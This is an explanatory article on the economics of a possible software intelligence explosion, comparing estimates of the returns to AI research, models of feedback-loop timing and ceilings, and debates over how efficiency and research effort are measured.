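The loop sustains itself if the result is above 1. Capability here is a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both efficiency and effort triple every year, which gives a return of 1. Based on how ECI scores rise with computing power, they estimate that scores rise 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural log of algorithmic efficiency, or about 4.5 points per doubling. For the loop to sustain itself, each point must raise research effort by about 15%, because the product of the three numbers must reach 1, and 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is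 roughly 1.

They know least about the middle number. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of 0.56. It would have to be about 1.8 times as large to reach 1.

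If the other two numbers stay the same, each point must add only about 1.5% to 3% to research effort to produce Naam's range. His follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, offers one piece of evidence for such a low figure. OpenAI's researchers each used 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as before, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. The table shows how the result changes with the assumed rise in research effort.

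| Rise in research effort over 16 ECI points | Loop strength | Times stronger it would need to be |
|---|---|---|
| 12-fold | 1.0 | already at the threshold |
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 1.6-fold | 0.19 | 5.2 |
| 1.3-fold | 0.11 | 9.4 |

The middle number is also the most disputed. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Counting experiments also leaves out any improvement in how well researchers choose them, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that the count rose as more computing power became available. The result also depends on the period measured. If the models had gained only 8 points while experiments rose 1.6-fold, the loop would need to be 2.6 times stronger instead of 5.2.

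The return to research is uncertain enough that the conclusion could reverse. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year. If effort still only triples, the return is about 2.1, and the fourfold productivity figure then gives a loop strength of about 1.2, enough for the loop to sustain itself. But the return is lower if total effort is growing faster than assumed, and OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. The figure of 6.5 is better measured, but it depends on the assumption that better algorithms raise capability in the same way as more computing power.

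A larger problem is that these calculations average over a period when AI mostly assisted people. Cunningham and colleagues expect each new point of capability to add more to research than earlier points did. Newer data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) fit this expectation. The estimated success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Naam's estimate is therefore better evidence about the loop in 2026 than about one in which AI does all the research.

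A loop below the threshold can also speed up software progress a lot while companies keep adding people and chips. If its strength stays at 0.56, progress settles at about 2.3 times the rate that those added people and chips would produce alone. At 0.1 to 0.2, the range Naam's estimate implies, the loop adds only 11% to 25% to that rate.

Naam argues that full automation wouldn't remove the diminishing returns. In a follow-up, he examines experiments with teams of AI agents and finds that, on hard problems, each doubling of the team adds at most a fixed amount to its output, and often less. If every doubling of software efficiency requires a fixed percentage more research, a workforce like this eventually falls behind that requirement, however large it gets. Eth and Davidson instead assume in their illustrative model that doubling the number of researchers doubles their output, and Naam calculates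 that Chan and colleagues assume it multiplies output by about 2.6.

The experiments give good reason not to treat a million copies as a million independent scientists. But they mostly involve many agents working on the same problem. An AI company has many problems to work on at once, and Naam accepts that output can rise in proportion to the number of agents when their jobs are independent. Better software would also make each agent more capable, an effect that can't be tested by adding copies of today's models.

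## The case for a large burst that ends

No physical process can accelerate forever, so the useful question may be when an intelligence explosion would end. On the middle view, AI research speeds up strongly for a time and then slows down. How much AI improves before the slowdown matters more than whether the slowdown comes. The usual equations can't be used to estimate that improvement, because they include nothing that would end the acceleration.

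### Why the usual equations run to infinity

When AI does all the research, the growth equation introduced earlier makes the rate of improvement a power of the current level of technology:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{m}$$

Here *m* stands for 1 + λ − β, so it is above 1 exactly when *r* is. When *m* is above 1, *A* becomes infinite at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec weakened his assumption about how much new knowledge speeds up computers and still found a singularity. His *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) solved the equation for values of *m* only slightly above 1 and found one there too. For example, a technology that starts out growing at 10% a year becomes infinite after ten years if *m* is 2, and after a hundred years if *m* is 1.1.

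To see why, add up the time that each small gain takes on the way to infinity. If the rate of improvement at level *A* is *f*(*A*), the total is

$$t^{*} = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

The gains come faster as *A* rises, and for every power above 1 they speed up enough to make the total time finite. Ord points out that not all accelerating growth has this property. If *f*(*A*) is *A* log *A*, *A* grows faster than any exponential but is still finite at every date. This could happen if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each one's output rose with the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from each other. Such cases are rare in a continuous model, though, and a small amount of duplicated effort would be enough to rule this one out.

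Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes in a literal infinity. Researchers usually take it as a sign that the equation stops working earlier. Even if the equation works for only a few years, most of the rise in capability could happen in those years.

### Rounds that take time

The continuous equation assumes that every improvement starts helping with research the instant someone finds it. Ord compares this with a microphone placed too close to a loudspeaker. The sound has to travel from the speaker to the microphone before the next increase in volume, so at 30 metres the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart. Such short steps look almost like a smooth curve, but a round of AI development can take months or years.

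Ord therefore counts rounds, and writes the level after each one as the previous level plus a gain:

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n)$$

By any given round, only finitely many gains have occurred and each is finite, so *A* is finite however steeply *f* rises. If *f*(*A*) is *A*², the continuous equation gives a singularity, while in the version with rounds *A* grows extremely fast but never becomes infinite.

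*A* can become infinite by a definite date only if infinitely many rounds fit into the time before it. This depends on the generation time, the time one full round of the feedback loop takes. If *T*ₙ is the length of round *n* and Δ*A*ₙ is the gain made in it, Ord's theorem says that there is a singularity if and only if

$$\sum_{n} T_n \text{ is finite} \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{n} \Delta A_n \text{ is infinite}$$

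He calls the requirement on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who wrote about fitting infinitely many steps into a finite journey. Rounds of 1 year, ½ a year, ¼ of a year and so on meet it because they add up to two years. Rounds of 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also get shorter, but they fail the condition because their total grows without limit. The requirement on gains, the boundlessness condition, is much easier to meet. The gains can even shrink, as long as their total has no upper limit.

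This result undermines models that reach infinity by treating feedback as instantaneous. For example, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a singularity within six years, and the result applies to that simulation if real generation times can't shrink towards zero.

But the theorem is a poor guide to how alarming a process would be. In one of Ord's examples, round *n* takes 1/*n* units of time and multiplies *A* by 2 to the power *A*. This process never produces a singularity. In another, round *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 units and adds only 1/*n* to *A*, and this process does produce one. Yet if both start at *A* = 1, the first passes 10⁶⁰⁰ in its fourth round, after about two units of time. By then, the second has only reached about 3, and its singularity is almost 100 units away. Ord hopes his distinctions carry over from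 infinite mathematics to the finite world, but says there is no guarantee they do.

### Solomonoff's example with a shortest round

The best-known loop in which each round is shorter than the last comes from *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. He assumed that human computer scientists halve the cost of computing every four years, and that an equally large community of AI systems would shorten that to two years.

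Ord's simplified version follows the same timetable as Chalmers's example of machines that build ever faster successors, with a singularity after four years. Suppose instead that no round can take less than three months:

| Doublings completed | Computing speed | Time taken with no shortest round | Time taken with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 24 months | 24 months |
| 2 | 4× | 36 months | 36 months |
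| 3 | 8× | 42 months | 42 months |
| 4 | 16× | 45 months | 45 months |
| 5 | 32× | 46.5 months | 48 months |
| 6 | 64× | 47.3 months | 51 months |
| 13 | 8,192× | 48 months, less about four hours | 72 months |

With the minimum doubling time, the growth rate stops rising after the fourth doubling, so there is no singularity. Speed still grows 16-fold every year from then on, compared with about 1.4-fold at the start. Thirteen doublings take six years, compared with four without the minimum and 26 at the original pace.

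Solomonoff thought his equations would fail before growth became infinite, but that growth of at least 100-fold was very likely first. With spending of ten million dollars a year on AI systems, the equations reach infinity about 11 years after the cost of computing has fallen far enough. The research community grows tenfold in roughly the first ten years and tenfold again in about one more, so all growth beyond 100-fold happens in the last six weeks. His prediction would therefore still hold if a limit took effect in those six weeks.

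Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the length of a round can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, and improving the main stage of model training takes months. An AI system can revise the software around a model in seconds, but this changes only a small part of the whole. A model that kept redesigning this software without changing itself would probably run out of improvements quickly. AI might greatly shorten the slower processes, but each seems likely to have some minimum length. This is a convincing reason to expect a limit on speed, though it doesn't show whether the shortest useful round would last three months or three days.

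### From human speed to machine speed

Ord considers it plausible that each round would raise *A* by a fixed percentage. With a limit on generation time and a limit on *A* itself, progress would then go through four phases:

| Phase | What happens | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do the research | Steady, at human speed |
| 1 | AI takes over more of the work and rounds get shorter | Rising |
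| 2 | Rounds are as short as they can get | Steady, at machine speed |
| 3 | AI approaches a ceiling | Falling to zero |

The whole curve would look like a stretched S with an unusually steep middle. The growth rate rises only in phase 1, though most of the total improvement might come in phase 2.

This picture depends heavily on each round adding a fixed percentage. If each round added a fixed amount instead, growth in phase 2 would be linear. If *r* stayed above 1, each round would bring a larger percentage gain than the last, and growth would keep accelerating even after rounds stopped getting shorter. A minimum generation time is therefore enough to prevent a singularity, but ending the acceleration also requires falling returns or a ceiling.

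### Where the ceiling might be

Discussions of intelligence explosions often assume that the climb stops only at perfect rationality. Ord lists several places where it could stop sooner, given here roughly from the lowest to the highest:

- **The starting design.** The first systems to improve themselves might have flaws that they can't design their way out of.
- **Training data.** Some knowledge is hard to put into words or depends on local context, so an otherwise very capable system might be unable to learn certain skills.
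- **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network might be far worse than the best possible program for the same computer.
- **The type of hardware.** Similarly, the best silicon chip might be far from the physical limit on computing.
- **Physical resources.** Even with ideal programs and machines, the solar system has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
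- **Intelligence itself.** A perfect reasoner would still need experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't predict every chaotic system.

Two intelligence explosions might therefore end at very different levels, depending on the design each started from. An explosion could also end because a system becomes too large and complicated to improve further, well before it is the best possible system of its kind.

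The higher ceilings are far above the human level. Chalmers adds that even if gains in intelligence soon diminished, modest gains combined with a large increase in speed would have some of the same effects as an explosion.

The growth equation can't produce a plateau on its own, because in it each doubling is harder than the last by the same factor, however advanced the technology is. Estimating the size of a burst therefore requires adding a ceiling and guessing its height.

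### Three years of progress in one

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden simulate an intelligence explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the arrival of advanced AI. The simulation begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which multiplies research labour by 900. It assumes that the stock of chips stays fixed and that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe or legal.

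Three quantities largely determine the result:

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to research (*r*) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Each factor of ten corresponds to about one year of AI progress at recent rates. A fourth, less important quantity is how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work in parallel.

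After the initial speed-up, the simulation calculates the length of each software doubling from the length of the previous one and the current value of *r*. It then lowers *r* by a constant amount per doubling, so that *r* reaches zero at the ceiling and even a run that starts with very high returns must eventually slow down.

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random from these ranges:

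| Amount of AI progress, at recent rates | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

These figures refer to overall progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent progress came from better software and half from more computing power, so if computing power stays fixed, three years of progress requires six years' worth of software improvements. About three years passed between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT, and about three more between ChatGPT and OpenAI's o3.

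Feedback contributes less to these results than the title suggests. With the middle values, *r* falls to 1 only a sixth of the way to the limit, and by then the pace is at most about a third higher than just after the initial jump. If software progress became six times as fast and stayed there, three years of overall progress would fit into one. The assumed range gives a jump of at least that size about 60% of the time. Fitting ten years into one would require a twentyfold jump, which has a probability of about 17%. Both probabilities are close to the simulation's results, so the runs that accelerate must roughly cancel out those that slow down or hit the ceiling. Over the first year, suddenly having 900 times as much labour matters more than whether *r* is above or below 1.

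In reality the labour would probably arrive gradually, and weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easier improvements. A version of the simulation with a five-year build-up gives 59% for three years and 32% for ten. The ten-year figure is higher than it is without the build-up, partly because this version starts further from the limits and with a higher *r*.

### How much of the simulation is judgement

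All three ranges involve guesswork. Davidson and Houlden based the range for the initial speed-up partly on a survey of five AI researchers, who estimated that overall progress would become 2 to 20 times as fast. Several other methods gave estimates of 15 to 28 times for software progress. Davidson and Houlden chose 8 as the middle value to be cautious.

Their estimate of *r* starts at 1.4, based on data about computer vision. They double it because better training makes models more capable as well as cheaper, then raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer try out ideas on ever larger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns would probably worsen before full automation. Each step is reasonable, but the final figure is so close to 1 that revising any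 one of them could change the conclusion. Without the doubling, for instance, *r* would be about 0.6. A later simulation, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, produces a software intelligence explosion in 49% of runs.

The distance to the ceiling is the least certain of the three. Davidson and Houlden guess that training the first fully automated researcher would take 10²⁸ computations, which is four factors of ten more than human learning takes, or two to six with the uncertainty included. They add another four to ten for inefficiencies in human learning, such as limited data, time spent on irrelevant things and biological constraints on the brain. The inefficiencies they list add up to as many as 14 factors of ten, but they reduced this to ten because 14 seemed extremely high and might have counted some gains twice.

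They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and write that "the exact numbers here are obviously not to be trusted". They conclude more broadly that, averaged over a year, AI progress could easily be more than 3 times as fast as it has been and might be more than 10 times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a fundamentally new approach to AI. Others expect much less. Davidson and Houlden mention that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt a software intelligence explosion would last for more than a factor of ten.

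### What could happen before it ends

Six years of progress at recent rates would multiply the effective computing power behind AI by about a million. Davidson and Houlden use an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt to describe what this might mean for a company that began with 30,000 AI systems, each as capable as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company would end up with 30 million systems that thought 120 times as fast as a person. The gap in ability between these systems and top experts would be about three times the gap between top experts and typical ones. If progress then stopped completely, the company would still have the 30 million systems.

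Ord makes a similar point about speed. If AI made research ten times as fast and the growth rate never rose again, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. A company six months ahead of its rival would then have a lead equivalent to five years of human-paced work, which could be enough to win outright. Larger jumps between models also give society less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems before much more powerful ones arrive. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, if *r* stayed at its estimated level and nothing else slowed progress.

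Solomonoff worried about this in 1985 and asked readers to imagine receiving relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers in a single year, when each might take a person years to understand. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that governments and other institutions would have to make decisions much faster than they were designed to, with no time for slow trial and error. A later plateau would give them time to adapt, but they might not be able to reverse what had already happened, such as a seizure of power.

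The hoped-for benefits, such as the cures for all known diseases and the end to poverty that Chalmers mentions, don't require endless acceleration or infinite intelligence either. Some would probably arrive after the burst ends, because clinical trials and construction take time however clever the researchers are.

How much this matters depends on how high the ceiling is. If the burst ended after a single tenfold gain, it would bring forward about one year of progress at recent rates.

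## Do the returns to AI research outpace its growing difficulty?

A ceiling matters only if the feedback loop accelerates towards it. In the simplest model, that happens only when *r*, the returns to research, exceeds 1. People who expect progress to continue and people who expect it to stall disagree first about *r*. Published central estimates run from about 0.8 to 1.9, and nearly all of their uncertainty ranges include 1.

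### Dividing one growth rate by another

It is hard to measure λ (how much additional effort speeds up research) and β (how quickly ideas get harder to find) separately, but a pair of growth rates is enough to estimate their ratio. In the equation for research progress, rising effort pushes up the growth rate of software efficiency, and rising efficiency drags it down. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, the two effects must have cancelled out:

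$$\lambda\, g_E = \beta\, g_A, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_E}$$

Here g_A is the growth rate of software efficiency, and g_E is the growth rate of research effort. Suppose efficiency doubles every year while effort doubles every 18 months. Over three years, efficiency doubles three times and effort doubles twice, so *r* is 1.5. Economists usually use continuous growth rates, where doubling every year is a rate of 0.69 and tripling every year is 1.10.

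The shortcut depends on steady growth. The ratio comes out too low if efficiency growth was speeding up during the period, because some of the effect of the additional effort went into the acceleration, and too high if it was slowing down. Most of the disagreement, though, comes from deciding what to count as efficiency and effort.

### Chess tests, authors and papers

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers record how much each update raises its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied these records in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). They converted each gain into the increase in computing time that would have raised the rating by the same amount, with about 99 Elo points equal to one doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran each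 day on proposed changes. They estimated *r* at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so 1 is only slightly more than one standard error above the estimate. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence against a runaway process, if AI research is anything like work on chess engines.

The same researchers also looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. For each field, they had only an average rate of improvement over several years, which they compared with the number of people publishing in it. They started from a vague assumption about *r* and updated it on this single data point. Their median estimates were above 1 in all four fields, but not by a statistically significant margin. They found an *r* of only about 0.25 for the whole US economy, so software research seems to have unusually high returns.

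In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used published papers as the input instead, because more productive researchers tend to publish more. Davidson and Houlden, whose simulation appears in the previous section, started from computer vision data and adjusted the result using their judgement.

| Estimate | Field | Central *r* | Range | Research input |
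|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Tests of proposed changes |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Computer vision data, then adjustments |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Published papers |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Published papers |

These ranges are not strictly comparable. The chess range is a 95% confidence interval, the ranges based on papers are 90% credible intervals, and Davidson and Houlden's range reflects their own judgement.

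Whether *r* exceeds the threshold can depend on how research input is measured. Ho and Whitfill also tried a second method for language models, using OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew at a rate of 0.85 a year and spending on computing power at 1.3. They gave computing power about two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, because an input's share of spending indicates how much it contributes if the company spends its money well. With that weighting, research effort grew at about 1.15 a year. Software efficiency grew at 1.1, so *r* was about 0.96, half the figure based on papers.

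Both inputs leave out ideas from elsewhere. Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, use a technique inspired by computer vision, and OpenAI draws on academic research. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of *r*. But outside ideas may be less useful to a leading company, because nobody knows in advance whether they will work in its much larger models.

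The output data are also an imperfect match, because the equation fits best when efficiency means how little computing power AI needs to run. The chess data come close to measuring this, but the computer vision data measure the computing power needed for training. However, the chess estimate uses experiments as the input, whereas a loop driven by AI labour would mainly increase the amount of thinking.

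### Research as a collection of tasks

All these estimates treat research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research organization that studies AI policy, finds this implausible. It would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), he divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress:

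- **Capability** (α) is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- **Efficiency** (ν) is how much research AI does on those tasks per unit of inference compute, the computing power used to run trained models.

The total supply of AI labour, *X*, is efficiency multiplied by the stock of inference compute, measured in human researchers. There are also *L* people, who can do any task. Both *L* and the stock of compute stay fixed. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, so doing more of one task can't fully make up for neglecting another.

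Research output *R* then has two upper limits:

$$R \le L + X \qquad \text{and} \qquad R \le \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

The limit on the left is the total supply of labour. Suppose there are 100 human researchers and AI labour equivalent to another 900. Even if AI learns to do every task, output can't exceed that of 1,000 researchers, because the same compute has to cover more tasks.

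The limit on the right is what people could achieve if they had unlimited AI labour and could concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI can do 90% of tasks and tasks can't replace each other at all (σ = 0), output can rise at most tenfold. With Tadepalli's preferred value of σ = 0.61, it can rise about 370-fold, but no further unless AI learns to do more tasks. Capability and efficiency therefore can't replace each other.

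To find out whether growth keeps accelerating, Tadepalli assumes that both improve steadily with the level of technology, *A*. Efficiency rises in proportion to *A* to the power η (eta), and the share of tasks that only people can do falls in proportion to *A* to the power −μ (mu). The limit on total labour eventually rises as *A* to the power η, and the limit set by people rises as *A* to the power μ/(1 − σ). Putting each into the equation for research progress gives the growth rate that it allows:

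$$A^{\lambda\eta-\beta} \qquad \text{and} \qquad A^{\lambda\mu/(1-\sigma)-\beta}$$

The growth rate keeps rising only if both exponents are positive, which gives the two conditions for a software intelligence explosion:

$$r_{\text{efficiency}} = \frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} > 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_{\text{capability}} = \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta} > 1$$

The efficiency condition applies the test of *r* to the cost of running AI. The capability condition is met if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles the limit set by people. In the long run, the lower of the two values determines what happens.

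In Tadepalli's model, AI never learns to do every task, but an explosion is still possible if the share left to people shrinks fast enough. Many earlier arguments assumed full automation from the start. This one depends on the speed of automation, which is easier to observe while it is happening.

### The central case

For the efficiency condition, Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast the computing power needed for a fixed result is falling:

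| What the estimate covers | Growth rate per year | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Running openly available models on graduate-level science questions | 1.17 | 1/2 |
| Training language models, 2012 to 2023 | 0.99 | 1/6 |
| Training image-recognition models | 0.92 | 1/6 |
| Training improvements that help equally at any scale | 0.09 | 1/6 |

The first estimate measures the right thing, but it covers few models and a short period, so he balances it with the other three. The weighted average is 0.92. For research effort he uses staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have grown at about 0.86 a year, or 2.4-fold. The central result is

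$$r_{\text{efficiency}} = \frac{0.92}{0.86} = 1.07$$

Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, when 2 times would only keep the growth rate steady.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none that are longer. For that length he uses METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 a year, and he attributes 46% of this to better software. He then uses data on how long tasks take people to estimate how much work each increase in the horizon would automate. The answer is an exponent of 1.31, which means that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. Apart from rounding,

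$$r_{\text{capability}} = \frac{1.31 \times 0.46 \times 1.93}{(1-0.61) \times 0.86} = 3.45$$

This estimate looks comfortably above 1, but the data behind it are thin. The exponent of 1.31 comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. If the fit includes all tasks longer than one hour, the exponent falls to 0.52 and the capability figure to about 1.4. If instead tasks can't replace each other at all, the capability figure is about 1.3. Under both assumptions together, it is about 0.5, well below the threshold of 1. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and clear instructions, so real research may contain more work that AI can't do.

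### Why the simulation gives about one half

To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli drew values for all six inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. The efficiency figure was the lower of the two in 80% of draws, so if the loop stalls in this model, the more likely reason is that efficiency improves too little.

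The rate of efficiency progress had by far the largest effect on the outcome. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest progress produced an explosion, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest progress did. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for learning the other five inputs together.

Tadepalli's 49% is the share of draws that produce an intelligence explosion, using ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. He warns that it is not the probability of an explosion, and the data are too noisy to support a precise probability. A result near one half was to be expected because the central efficiency figure is so close to 1. Lowering that figure by about 6% would prevent an explosion in the central case.

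The ranges may also be too narrow. For the growth rate of efficiency, Tadepalli averages the uncertainty reported for each source but doesn't add the disagreement between sources. His 95% range is 0.42 to 2.02, so the simulation almost never draws a value near 0.09, even though one of his four sources gives that figure.

### A tenfold disagreement about efficiency

Anson Ho collected estimates of software progress in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026). His best guess is that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold.

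The estimates vary this much partly because companies rarely reveal how much computing power they use. Researchers often have only a few models to compare, which can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the computing power. A fivefold gain every month would compound to more than 200 million times a year. Ho also describes a criticism that one of his own papers assumed all companies had equally good software at any given time. Without that assumption, the growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the paper's estimate.

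Much of the measured progress may have come from applying a few discoveries at ever larger scale. Ho describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared a modern transformer with an older type of neural network. To reach the same performance, the transformer needed about 6 times less computing power in a small training run and 26 times less in a run 30 times as large. Extending the trend to the size of recent models gives a saving of more than 20,000 times. Progress of this kind would stop if the supply of chips stopped growing, which is why the estimate restricted to improvements that help equally at any scale is only 0.09.

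That conclusion depends on extending the results to a scale 100,000 times that of the largest experiment. Past research may also be a poor guide to what research on a fixed set of chips would find. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found improvements that suit large training runs because they expected to have more computing power each year. AI systems working with a fixed supply of chips could look for improvements that make better use of smaller runs.

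Better training data may explain another large part of the gains. Companies spend billions of dollars on data, which staff counts don't include. If that spending has grown faster than staff, research effort has grown faster than the estimates assume, and the true *r* is lower.

Many earlier estimates of *r* assumed that efficiency triples each year, and Ho concludes that assuming a tenfold gain instead would roughly double them. But he also concludes that these estimates credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, which makes *r* look higher than it is. On balance, he considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before examining the evidence, though he doesn't rule it out.

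### Which researchers to count

Research effort is just as difficult to measure. A company's headcount includes people who do no research, and part of its growth may come from hiring people who were already doing similar work elsewhere. Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector have grown by only about 23% a year, compared with more than 130% for total staff at the leading companies. This table divides three of the rates of efficiency growth by three possible measures of effort:

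| Growth in efficiency per year | Staff at leading companies (0.86) | Staff and computing power at OpenAI (1.15) | Research and engineering staff across the sector (0.21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 (gains that help equally at any scale) | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| 0.92 (Tadepalli's average) | 1.07 | 0.80 | 4.4 |
| 2.30 (a tenfold gain each year) | 2.7 | 2.0 | 11 |

Some of these combinations are more reasonable than others. The whole sector's staff is probably too broad a measure of the effort behind progress at the leading companies, and the tenfold figure refers to training AI rather than running it. Tadepalli's main efficiency estimate also covers April 2024 to November 2025, while his staff figures go back to late 2022. Even so, with the same efficiency figure, one defensible measure of effort puts *r* at 0.8 and another puts it above 4.

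### When AI does the research

Every estimate so far comes from a period when people did nearly all the research. The equation was originally developed for whole economies, where effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. An intelligence explosion would increase research labour by factors of ten within a few years. Ho and Whitfill point out that the equation puts no limit on how much of this labour can be done in parallel, although some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

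The equation also assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles the supply of research labour. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues described earlier implies that each doubling of training efficiency raised research effort by only about 50%.

They also suggest estimating this effect from how companies spend their research budgets. Older data on the trade-off between training a better model and running a weaker one for longer imply that a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index is equivalent to having 15% to 30% more AI researchers. AI labour is only one input to research, so they multiply this figure by the share of research spending that goes on running AI to get the smaller effect on total research effort.

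The loop would reach the 15% per point it needs to sustain itself only if running AI accounted for somewhere between half and all of research spending. No company publishes that share. It is probably still low, but it should rise as AI takes over more of the work. If it reached 100%, the strength of the loop would be between about 1 and 2, enough to reach or pass the threshold. Spending on experiments would keep the share below 100%.

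In a July 2026 note about the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham call its numbers "very loose" and a first draft. They argue that AI companies could publish much more of the data needed to improve the estimates.

A METR experiment measures the returns to AI labour more directly, though in a very limited way. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a public challenge in which people also compete. According to Cunningham and colleagues, human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. If this pattern held for AI research in general, more AI labour would add little, and estimates based on human researchers would be too optimistic. However, the agents' results came from a single run, and better models might find improvements that these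 agents missed.

Even if the returns to AI labour are high, the acceleration could be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that help improve algorithms from the broader abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. AI might keep improving at programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, while abilities that depend on scarce data improve much more slowly. In that case *r* could stay above 1 for algorithms without a similar acceleration in most other kinds of work.

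## Would a shortage of computing power stop the loop?

Researchers need compute to test their ideas. The test of whether *r* exceeds 1 leaves this out and assumes that more AI researchers always bring more progress. Small experiments can also mislead. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described how many software changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". If AI labour grew a thousandfold while the number of chips available for experiments stayed the same, most of the new researchers might have little to do.

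### Combining thinking with experiments

Economists describe this problem by splitting research effort, *E* in the equation for research progress, into two inputs:

$$E = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

*K* is experiment compute and *L* is research labour from people and AI together, both set to 1 at today's level. The weight α (alpha) is the importance of compute. If α is 0.5, a small percentage increase in compute helps as much as the same percentage increase in labour. The parameter ρ (rho) determines how easily one input can replace the other. It is another way of writing the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), here between labour and experiments rather than between different research tasks.

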